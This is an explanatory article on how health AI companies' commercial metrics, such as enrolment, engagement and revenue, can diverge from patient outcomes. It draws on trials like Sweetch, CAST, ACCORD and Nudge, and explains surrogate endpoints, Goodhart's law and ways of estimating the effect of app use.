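# When commercial success metrics for health AI diverge from patient outcomes

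## What counts as success for a health AI product, and for whom?

Health AI is software that uses machine learning to do part of the work of health care. Some products estimate which hospital patients are about to become dangerously ill. Others coach people at risk of diabetes or answer questions about symptoms. Companies sell them to hospitals, insurers and employers, or offer them directly to the public. They describe their progress much as other software companies do, in terms of customers signed, people enrolled, activity in the product and revenue. Patients, however, need to live longer, be ill less and get the right care in time.

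Commercial metrics and patient outcomes can improve together, but they do not always. The number of customers or logins is a proxy measure, which people use in place of what they care about because it is quicker or cheaper to count. How reliable it is depends on what else has to happen before a sale or login benefits a patient.

### The chain from sale to health

A sale improves someone's health only through a series of steps, any of which can succeed while the next one fails. A customer signs a contract and switches the product on, and people use it. Their use changes care, which here includes what patients do for themselves. A bodily measurement such as blood pressure then improves, and the patient avoids a disease, recovers function or lives longer. Some products skip the bodily measurement. For example, a patient with an overwhelming infection can survive because they received an antibiotic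 earlier.

| Step | What people count | Who mostly judges by it | How the next step can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | Customers, people covered, revenue | Investors, lenders | The hospital delays installation, or employees never hear of the benefit |
| Product switched on | Adoption: how many hospitals, clinicians or patients have it in place | Hospital managers, employers | Alerts go to a screen that nobody reads |
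| Product used | Engagement: logins, sessions, messages, days before people stop | Company product teams, investors, employers | People open the app and change nothing |
| Care changed | Process measures: whether a step of care took place, such as antibiotics within three hours | Clinicians, hospital quality departments | The extra care goes to patients who did not need it |
| Surrogate outcome moved | A bodily measurement that stands in for health, such as blood sugar | Clinicians, insurers | The measurement improves and the disease does not |
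| Patient outcome moved | Death, illness, function, symptoms, quality of life | Patients, and insurers through later costs | |

The number of people who use a product can be much smaller than the number its contracts cover. Hinge Health, which sells online treatment for muscle and joint pain, reported 2,830 clients at the end of 2025, with contracts covering 25 million people. It had 782,890 members, about 3% of those covered. The company reports an "annual yield" of 3.9% because it divides by the average number of people eligible during the year, roughly 20 million. Most people whom an employer covers do not need physical therapy in a given year, so a low share is not a sign of failure, but only the members could have benefited from the treatment.

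### One product along the chain

Sweetch is a phone app for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. It comes with a Bluetooth scale, tracks weight and movement, and sends prompts that an algorithm adapts to the user's behaviour. It involves no human coach. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) compared it with human coaching in 368 overweight or obese adults at two US sites. They randomly referred half to the app and half to year-long remote programmes with human coaches, and did not intervene further. The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial. Sweetch's maker was paid for providing the service but did not analyse the data.

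The trial starts when a patient is referred, after the product has been sold. Judged by how many people started and finished, the app is clearly a better product than human coaching. Of the 183 people the researchers referred to the app, 171 (93.4%) started, compared with 153 of 185 (82.7%) for human coaching. Completion was also higher with the app, at 63.9% compared with 50.3%, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

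Use was less regular than one would expect from the completion rate. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) found that 151 of the app's users opened it on a median of 98 out of 330 days during the first eleven months, and that monthly use declined over the year.

For a lifestyle programme, "care changed" mostly means that the person eats differently or moves more. Lalani and colleagues asked 128 users which features had helped them reach their goals, and 64 named the digital scale. Only 37 said the push notifications, which carry most of the AI-driven personalisation, had helped, and 39 disagreed. The researchers conclude that it remains uncertain how much the personalisation contributes.

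Then comes the surrogate outcome. The main test in the trial was whether participants kept their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, below 6.5% and also met one of three targets after a year:

- weight loss of at least 5%
- weight loss of at least 4% together with 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- a fall in HbA1c of at least 0.2 percentage points

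In the app group, 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), compared with 59 of 185 (31.9%) in the coached group. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points. They ruled out a shortfall of more than about 8 points.

The app led by almost 11 points on starting and almost 14 on finishing, but its health results were no better. The additional people who started may have been those least ready to change, or coaches may have done more for the people they reached. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, but ranking the two programmes by enrolment would have suggested a difference in health that did not appear.

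A one-year study of 368 people is too short and too small to show whether an app prevents the heart attacks, kidney failure or vision loss that diabetes can cause. The argument for such a benefit relies on older research. Johns Hopkins Medicine cites the original Diabetes Prevention Program study, in which human-led coaching cut the risk of developing type 2 diabetes by 58%. It is reasonable to infer that app users who reach a one-year target get the same protection, but nobody has yet observed this.

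### Why the early numbers come first

Engagement with Sweetch was also easier and faster to measure than its effect on health. The app recorded every opening automatically, so the engagement data had no gaps. To measure results, research staff had to weigh people and test their blood at clinic visits, and participants wore wrist monitors for a week each month. Enrolment began in October 2021, the last follow-up took place in December 2024 and the results appeared in October 2025. By then the company had updated the app several times. A firm that must decide next month which features to keep, or report to shareholders next quarter, will use engagement data because it can't wait years for health results.

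Early numbers are also the ones that a company can move by its own effort. Omada Health, for example, sells virtual coaching for diabetes, blood pressure and we, with human coaches and AI tools working together. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, shows that sales and marketing costs rose 32% that year, to $90 million. More than half of the increase went on fees to partner organisations for helping to enrol members. A company can raise enrolment quite reliably by spending money, much more reliably than it can lower blood sugar that way. Once a company aims at a number, the number may also stop tracking what it stood for, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

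The people who judge success often have their own reasons to stop before they reach patient outcomes. When Omada arranged a loan in 2023, the lenders made a second $30 million available only if the company reached $120 million in yearly revenue and held enough cash, a sensible condition for lenders who want to be repaid. Omada's "customer satisfaction rate" of over 90% comes from surveys of its contacts at the employers, insurers and other organisations that buy its programmes, so it measures buyers' satisfaction with the launch and the service, which might differ from patients' satisfaction.

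Buyers also ask about health. Omada sends them reports on enrolment, engagement, clinical results and satisfaction, and warns investors that its revenue depends on engagement, clinical outcomes and cost savings. An insurer that expects to pay for a member's care in ten years has a direct interest in that member's health, while an employer whose staff change jobs every few years has less of one.

### Two headline figures and their definitions

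Omada Health reported more than 886,000 members at the end of 2025. It counts anyone whose participation it billed for at least once in the preceding 12 months, so a person who joined in February and gave up in March still counts in December. It also says that more than 55% of members in its programmes for weight, diabetes and blood pressure are "still engaged" in month 12. A member qualifies by logging in, messaging a coach, or recording a weight, blood pressure or glucose value at least once that month. Since most of Omada's devices transmit readings automatically, stepping on the scale once seems to be enough. Many health apps have lower retention, but Omada could report the same figure if those members were each active on only one day that month, whatever their readings were.

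The best-known figures for chatbots come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, published in January 2026. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health care, that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sends such a message each week, and that more than 40 million people do so every day. The user figures include anyone who submits at least one prompt on the subject. "Healthcare" includes questions about insurance, which account for 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week, and OpenAI does not state alongside the figures how it decided which other messages to count.

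Such choices change the result. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million conversations that US adults volunteered between July 2025 and June 2026, found that one in ten was about health. That is twice OpenAI's figure, but the study covers one country and classifies each conversation by its main subject, so the two figures do not conflict and neither is the "true" share.

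Usage figures can also look more striking than they are when no baseline is given. For example, OpenAI says that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm, and presents this as a sign that people turn to ChatGPT when clinics are closed. But those nine hours are only 38% of the day, so more than six in ten conversations would fall outside them even if use were spread evenly around the clock. This comparison is rough, because people sleep for part of the time outside clinic hours.

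OpenAI offers individual stories as evidence that health improved. In one, a woman in San Francisco described her mother's sudden loss of vision to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother, in Indonesia, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. If the account is right, using ChatGPT led to a better outcome for the patient. Such stories can't show how often this happens, because a company choosing them has no reason to include people whom a chatbot wrongly reassured.

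### Benefits that do not need better health

Usage is still a useful measure because people rarely benefit from an app they never open, although a notification alone can prompt someone to take a walk. The number of people an app reaches also matters. About 97.6 million US adults have prediabetes, and fewer than 1% of those eligible join a prevention programme. If an app does as well per referral as a human coach and never runs out of appointments, it could prevent more diabetes by taking more people.

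A health AI product can be useful even when it doesn't improve health. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, includes a Canadian trial in which software planned the placement of radioactive implants for 41 men with prostate cancer. The radiation doses were no different from those in manual plans, but planning took less time, and a hospital could reasonably buy the software just to save that time. A tool that drafts a rural doctor's visit notes, or a chatbot that helps a patient overturn an insurer's refusal to pay, can also be useful without changing anyone's health. Sometimes a product both saves time and improves health. In another small trial in the review, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a conversational AI reached the right dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care, and far more of them got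 their blood sugar under control.

Omada's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its service, rose by 5.1 percentage points in 2025, mainly because the company needed less staff time per member. Those savings go to shareholders unless Omada lowers its prices.

### How researchers measure accuracy and benefit

Many health AI products make predictions, and a few terms describe how well they predict. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A tool raises alerts for 150 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is 30 out of 150, or 20%. Positive predictive value falls when the condition is rarer. If only 10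 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same tool would catch 6 of them and raise about 125 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in twenty would be right.

Such tools usually give each patient a risk score, and someone then chooses the score that triggers an alert. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 90 and 40, and two without it score 50 and 20. The patient with sepsis scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A vendor can quote a good AUROC without telling the buyer how many false alarms the nurses will face.

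External validation means testing a model on patients from places other than where it was developed. Suppose doctors at the first hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect sepsis. A model can score well there by using the order itself as a sign of sepsis. At a second hospital, where every patient gets the test, the order no longer helps identify sepsis, so the model's accuracy drops.

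Even an accurate tool may not help patients, and researchers need to compare groups to find out whether it does. In a before-and-after study, they measure people, introduce the product and measure again. In a randomised trial, they assign the product by chance, so that the groups differ in little else. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a trial of Alive-PD, an automated programme for prediabetes. Over six months, HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points in the programme group and by 0.18 points in the group with usual care. Researchers running a before-and-after study would have credited the programme with the full 0.26 points, when the difference between the groups was only 0.08. People often join a study when their readings are high or they are newly motivated, so some improvement follows anyway. The gap was wider for fasting blood sugar, which fell by 7.4 mg/dL with the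 programme and 2.2 mg/dL with usual care, so the programme did have an effect.

The same point applies to the Sweetch trial, which had no group without a programme. A fall of 0.2 points in HbA1c was enough to meet its target, and the average fall in Alive-PD's usual-care group was close to that. The trial is good evidence that the app matches human coaching, but much weaker evidence of how much either one helped.

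Even so, it is a stronger test than most products of its kind have faced. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a 2026 review of 11 studies, included only one randomised trial. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, the published plan for the Sweetch trial, notes that earlier results for digital programmes came mainly from non-randomised studies, comparisons with something less than standard coaching, or analyses that counted only people who kept to the programme.

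## When is a stand-in measure a safe guide to patient benefit?

A buyer needs to know what happens to patients when a product changes an early measure, such as logins or blood pressure readings. A correlation between the measure and health can't show this on its own, though it is the common argument for trusting the measure. Suppose people who record their blood pressure every day have fewer strokes than people who record it once a month. An app that gets more people to record daily might prevent strokes. But if daily recorders have fewer strokes because they are careful people who also take their tablets, persuading everyone else to record would change very little.

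### Effects that bypass the proxy

A product's effect on patients has two parts:

effect on the outcome = (effect on the proxy × effect of the proxy on the outcome) + effects that bypass the proxy

A hypothetical program adjusts blood pressure drugs for 1,000 elderly people. Over five years, it keeps their systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) 10 mmHg lower than usual care would. If each 1 mmHg reduction prevents 0.4 deaths in a group of this size, the lower pressure prevents 4 deaths. But the program also raises doses faster than a doctor would, and the resulting falls and kidney injuries cause 7 extra deaths, so 3 more people die than under usual care. The company could still truthfully report a large drop in blood pressure and cite good evidence that lower blood pressure saves lives.

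The multiplication is a simplification, because it assumes that every unit of the proxy does the same amount of good, but it shows what a correlation leaves out. If something else causes both the proxy and the outcome, the correlation between them can differ from the proxy's effect on the outcome. A correlation also doesn't show how a new product affects patients by other routes. Those effects can also be good for patients. An exercise app might strengthen someone's heart without changing their blood sugar, and a study that measured only blood sugar would underrate it.

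### Prentice's criteria

Medical statisticians worked on this problem long before health AI, because drug companies want to finish trials sooner. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a measurement is a valid surrogate if a test of whether two treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate must help predict the outcome, and patients with the same surrogate readings must have the same risk whichever treatment they received. The second condition means that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

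Researchers often apply the definition as four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists:

1. The treatment improves the patient outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome correlate.
4. Once the analyst adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no statistically significant effect left on the outcome.

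Prentice's own example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the last condition is to meet. Researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without such a cancer had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with one faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

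A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice points out that smoking records could be used to compare two education programmes aimed at preventing lung cancer, but would be useless for judging a drug meant to prevent it. By the same reasoning, evidence that blood sugar is a good surrogate for one kind of diabetes treatment does not by itself show that it is a good surrogate for an app.

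To check the criteria, researchers need a randomised trial that recorded both the surrogate and the true outcome, with enough deaths or illnesses to analyse. This is the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace, so any saving comes only in later trials. Even with such a trial, the fourth condition is hard to test, since a treatment effect can lose statistical significance after adjustment for the surrogate just because the trial was small. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason researchers began to pool several trials.

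### Comparing effects across trials

With several trials, researchers can check whether treatments with bigger effects on the surrogate also have bigger effects on the outcome. They plot each randomised trial as one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

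A measure can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how much a treatment will help them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 women who had drug treatment before breast cancer surgery. Women whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the other women (hazard ratio 0.44). Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance barely predicted its effect on relapse or death (R² = 0.03).

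Buyse and colleagues explain how both results can be true. Women with less dangerous cancers tend to do well on both measures, whatever the treatment. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate, for example by giving stronger drugs after surgery to women whose tumours remain, which narrows the difference in survival.

The surrogate did well in another group of breast cancer trials. Buyse and colleagues tested how long women lived without a relapse as a stand-in for how long they lived overall, using 8 trials of one class of drug with 21,480 patients. R² was 0.85, which is strong enough to be useful, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 1.00.

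This test needs several randomised trials that measured both the stand-in and the patient outcome, preferably with individual patient records. Its result can also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, R² for the time until the disease worsened, as a surrogate for survival, was 0.98 across 10 early trials but 0.46 across a later set of 22. One likely reason is that, by the later trials, doctors had more treatments to offer after the disease worsened.

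The Sweetch trial, in which higher enrolment did not lead to better health results, gives one point on such a graph for usage figures. A firm that wanted to validate enrolment or logins as a surrogate would need many more trials like it to estimate R².

### Two trials in which the surrogate improved and more patients died

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. To test this, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled 1,498 people between six days and two years after a heart attack, all with at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review. The researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats before randomly assigning patients to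 continue the drug or take a placebo, so the stand-in measure had already improved in everyone who took part.

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers could not explain the excess. Non-fatal events, including fainting and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a study that did not measure deaths could easily have missed the harm.

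*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes.

The ACCORD trial tested intensive lowering of HbA1c, the measure of average blood sugar that many diabetes apps report. It randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0%, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0 to 7.9% (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008, *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*). After a year, HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group, so intensive treatment clearly lowered the surrogate.

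| | Intensive treatment | Standard treatment | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular causes | 352 | 371 | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |
| Death from any cause | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

The researchers ended the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years. The 54 additional deaths were about one per hundred patients. This evidence is weaker than that from CAST because the confidence interval for deaths barely excludes no difference. In *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016), a follow-up of the same patients, total deaths no longer differed clearly between the groups, but cardiovascular deaths were still higher after intensive treatment.

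How doctors lower blood sugar seems to matter, as well as how far they lower it. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 people that also brought HbA1c down to 6.4%. ADVANCE had 7% fewer deaths with intensive treatment, a difference that chance could explain. Severe low blood sugar affected 16.2% of ACCORD's intensive group but only 2.7% of ADVANCE's. Low blood sugar may not explain ACCORD's extra deaths, since NEJM Journal Watch notes that few deaths in the trial were attributable to it. The ADVANCE patients also started with lower HbA1c, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference in deaths.

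*Glucose-Lowering and the Risk of Cardiovascular Events With Antidiabetic Therapies* covered a much larger set of trials and found no significant association between the size of the fall in HbA1c and the risk of major cardiovascular events. Maiorino, Longo and colleagues (2021), in *Improvement of glycemic control and reduction of major cardiovascular events*, still call the contribution of blood sugar control an open question. A fall in HbA1c is therefore poor grounds for claiming fewer heart attacks, though these findings don't imply that an app that helps people with prediabetes walk more is dangerous.

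### What happens when people aim at the number

The doctors in these trials wanted their patients to live, but a company may be trying to raise the stand-in measure itself, which creates further problems. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The health AI examples below are invented.

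*Regressional* Goodhart comes from choosing the highest score when scores are partly luck. Suppose an insurer pilots 20 coaching apps, and the top-scoring app helps 6 percentage points more people reach their target weight than the average app. If half of the variance between the pilots' results is chance, the insurer should expect a true lead of about 3 points. The top-scoring app is still the best choice, and the insurer can correct for luck by discounting its lead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to overcome, although it affects every imperfect measure.

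*Extremal* Goodhart happens when someone pushes a measure outside the range where it was informative. For example, users who get three reminders a day may exercise more than users who get one, but software that keeps adding reminders may reach thirty, at which point people silence their phones. Nobody could have learned this from the original data, because no user in it received thirty.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. A company notices that members who weigh themselves every day lose more weight, so it offers prizes for daily weigh-ins. Weigh-ins go up, but if motivation caused both the weighing and the weight loss, the prizes don't change members' weight.

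The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. An employer pays a coaching company for each member who is active in a given month, hoping to reward useful coaching. The company sends inactive members a notification on the last day of the month and counts anyone who taps it as active. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

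Optimising a flawed measure sometimes only wastes effort and sometimes does damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the difference depends on the distribution of the gaps between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are not especially rare. For instance, most frequent users of a symptom checker may have good reasons to use it, while a few check compulsively out of anxiety. A system that optimises for use will tend to produce more of these compulsive users.

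### The case for using surrogates anyway

Health AI companies should not always wait for data on deaths, because trials that measure deaths need more patients and longer follow-up. Suppose 4% of patients would die during a study without the product, and the product prevents one in ten of those deaths. Under the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need about 36,000 people in each group to detect the benefit reliably, but only about 250 in each group to detect a 5 mmHg fall in blood pressure. In the breast cancer trials where relapse was a good surrogate, it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. Waiting for data on deaths would have left patients who could have benefited without the treatment in the meantime.

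Blood pressure is probably the best example of a trustworthy surrogate. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. Drugs that lowered systolic pressure by 5 mmHg cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%, and larger reductions brought proportionally larger benefits. Deaths also fall by 13% for every 10 mmHg reduction, according to NIHR's *Lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease stroke and death*.

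Even so, blood pressure is an imperfect guide to what any single product will do. In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) compared effects on blood pressure and stroke across 18 drug trials and found an R² of 0.41 for systolic pressure and 0.64 for diastolic (the lower reading). They also estimated the "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest improvement in a surrogate from which one can confidently predict some benefit in a new trial. It was 7.1 mmHg of systolic pressure for strokes, but they could not estimate a threshold for deaths from all causes. An app that lowers systolic pressure by 3 mmHg may well prevent strokes, but its makers would need other evidence to show that it does.

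These trials also tested drugs. If an app lowers blood pressure by getting people to take those same drugs, we can reasonably expect similar benefits. But if users of another app repeat each measurement until they get a reading they like, their recorded pressure will fall without reducing their risk.

Drug regulators already accept some surrogates on condition that better evidence follows, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does through accelerated approval. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* describes a study of 50 products approved this way. Among products with a final decision, the decision came a median of 3.26 years after the first approval, which gives some idea of how much sooner patients could get them. Nineteen products had gained regular approval and three had left the market. But only nine of the 19 gained regular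 approval based on patient outcomes, while the other ten gained it based on surrogates again.

Many accepted surrogates have little evidence behind them. Emory University reports that for 22 of 37 surrogate markers that the FDA may accept in trials of drugs for chronic diseases, researchers found no published meta-analysis testing whether the marker is linked to any patient outcome. A company that relies on an accepted surrogate is therefore following normal practice, but that is a limited defence because the surrogate may not predict patient benefit.

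### Questions to put to any proxy

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, set out what researchers should disclose when the main result of a trial is a surrogate. Most of it applies equally well to logins, alerts or completed steps of care. Together with the problems that Goodhart's law describes, it suggests these questions:

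- Which patient outcome does the number stand in for, and why did nobody measure that outcome directly?
- In how many randomised trials did people change the number and then measure the outcome, and did bigger changes bring bigger benefits?
- Did those trials involve similar patients, and did they change the number in the same way as this product does?
- How large a change predicts a benefit, and does the product achieve it?
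- What else does the product do to patients or to the staff who care for them, and was the study large and long enough to detect harm?
- Who gains when the number rises, and could they raise it without helping anyone?
- Who will measure the outcome itself, and by when?

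## Do people who use a health app more become healthier because of it?

The heaviest users of a health app often improve the most, but this is weak evidence that the app helped them.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly give 100 people with depression an app and leave another 100 without it. After three months, they record how many points each person has improved on a symptom scale.

| Group | People | Average improvement |
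|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of the app | 40 | 8 points |
| Light users of the app | 60 | 2 points |
| Everyone given the app | 100 | 4.4 points |
| Control group | 100 | 4.4 points |

People given the app improved by an average of (40 × 8 + 60 × 2) ÷ 100 = 4.4 points, the same as the control group, so the app made no overall difference. Heavy users improved by 6 points more than light users, but presumably not because of the app. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the control group also contains about 40 people who would have used the app heavily, and they presumably improved by about 8 points without it. Perhaps they were more motivated or less ill to begin with.

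Equal averages show only that the app had no net effect. It could have helped each heavy user by 3 points and set each light user back by 2, which would also cancel out. Without a reason to expect harm, the simpler explanation is that the app affected neither group.

### Patients who replied "STOP"

A large US trial called Nudge had a very similar result. It tested text messages for patients who were late refilling prescriptions for heart and circulation drugs. Researchers randomly assigned 9,501 patients to usual care or to one of three kinds of text: a plain reminder, a reminder worded to encourage action, or the encouraging reminder plus a chatbot with preprogrammed questions about what was getting in the way. NIH Collaboratory's *Nudge Pragmatic Trial Finds No Improvement in Adherence to Cardiovascular Medications* (2024) reports that after a year the groups did not differ significantly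 in the share of days on which patients had their medication, or in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The texts did improve adherence modestly in the first three months.

In *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence*, Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues (2025) then looked only at the 6,948 patients who had received texts, 47% of whom replied at least once. Repliers had medication for 71% of days and non-repliers for 56%, and the gap was still 15.2 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for demographic and health differences. Despite the title, they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether engagement caused the better adherence.

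Replying probably caused little of the difference. Of the people who replied, 456 sent "STOP", which opted them out of the messages. Even they had medication for 9.6 percentage points more of the year than people who never replied, after the same adjustment. The messages are unlikely to explain this, since these patients had refused them. People who read their texts and bother to opt out may be better organised, and some of the patients who never replied may have changed their phone number.

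If replying raised adherence by 15 points, and 47% of patients replied, the text groups should have finished roughly 7 points ahead of usual care, unless the texts lowered adherence among those who didn't reply. In the trial's main result, the chatbot group finished only 2.3 points ahead (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.2), a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

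Researchers still publish this kind of comparison in support of text reminders. *Interaction with SMS text-reminders correlate with improved medication adherence and readmission rates* (Long, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared heart failure patients who interacted with reminders with patients who did not. Some of the researchers work for DrFirst, a health technology company. Nudge shows that a gap between such groups can appear even when the texts make little or no difference over a year.

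Some studies don't set out to measure health. *Rationale and Design of a Study to Assess the Engagement and Usefulness* describes a three-month study of Care4Today Connect, an app for people with heart or artery disease. The study has no comparison group, and it counts patients as engaged if they use at least one feature a week for at least 10 weeks. The researchers judge usefulness from a satisfaction survey of the engaged patients, and any score above 2 out of 5 counts as useful. The usefulness score therefore leaves out anyone who found the app useless and stopped using it in week three.

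### How researchers try to isolate the effect of use

A trial that randomly assigns an app measures the effect of offering it. Researchers need further assumptions to estimate how much of that effect comes from using the app. Lyndsay Nelson, Andrew Spieker and colleagues compared three ways to estimate this using two randomised trials of text messages for people with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure, according to VUMC News, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

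Researchers use *moderation* analysis to test whether a product has a larger effect on people who engage more. Nobody in the control group has the product, so researchers can't observe which members would have used it. They can predict this from traits recorded before the trial, such as age or comfort with technology, and compare likely users in both groups. They have to assume that those traits predict actual use well enough. Even if they do, likely users might benefit more for some reason other than their use.

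*Mediation* analysis divides the product's total effect into a part that passes through use and a part that doesn't. It assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both use and health. If motivation affects both, the result can be absurd. In a simple mediation analysis of the invented trial, heavy use would appear to provide a benefit of 6 points. Since 40% of people were heavy users, the average benefit would be 2.4 points. But the total effect was zero, so the analysis would also imply that the app did 2.4 points of harm by some other route.

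*Instrumental variable* analysis avoids this problem by using the random assignment, which affects how much people use the app but is unrelated to their motivation. Suppose the invented control group had improved by only 3.4 points, so that offering the app added 1 point on average. If all of that benefit went to the 40% who used the app heavily, they gained an average of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 points each, much less than the 6-point difference in the simple comparison.

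The calculation depends on the "exclusion restriction", the assumption that being given the app affects health only through the use that researchers measure. Spieker, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis*, consider it almost certainly false for text messages, because someone can read a reminder and take a tablet without replying. They therefore let the size of this other benefit vary. They define γ as the effect on people who would never reply, divided by the effect on people who would reply to every message. If benefit rises in a straight line with the reply rate, then:

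effect on people who reply to everything = average effect ÷ (γ + (1 − γ) × average reply rate)

When γ is 0, only repliers benefit, as in the standard method. When γ is 1, everyone benefits equally and replying is irrelevant.

REACH was a six-month trial of daily texts for 215 people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. The texts lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.76 percentage points more than the control condition (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On average, patients replied to 81.4% of the messages that asked for a reply.

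| Assumed γ | Fall in HbA1c, people who never reply | Fall in HbA1c, people who always reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The trial data fit every row equally well. Spieker and colleagues think the middle of the range is more plausible than either end, but they are judging from how text messages work and could not estimate this from the data. So there is good evidence that the programme lowered blood sugar, but almost none about whether replying to the messages made a difference.

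Even a correct value of γ would describe people who reply by choice, and the effect could be different for people whom a company persuades to reply. To test this directly, a company could give all its members the same app, send extra prompts or rewards to a random half, and compare the health of the two halves a year later. If the prompts or rewards raised use but the two halves were equally healthy, the extra use was not worth paying for.

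### A heart disease app whose users liked it

The CONNECT trial in Sydney recorded both app use and health (Redfern, Coorey and colleagues, 2020, *A digital health intervention for cardiovascular disease management in primary care*). The researchers randomly assigned 934 people who had cardiovascular disease, or were at risk of it, to usual care with or without a web app. The app took data from each patient's medical record, calculated their risk, and let them set and track goals. Patients could also receive health tips by email or text.

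The main outcome was whether patients had their blood pressure drugs and statins for at least 80% of days. After a year, 32.8% of the app group did, compared with 29.9% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. More people in the app group reported enough physical activity (87.0% compared with 79.7%).

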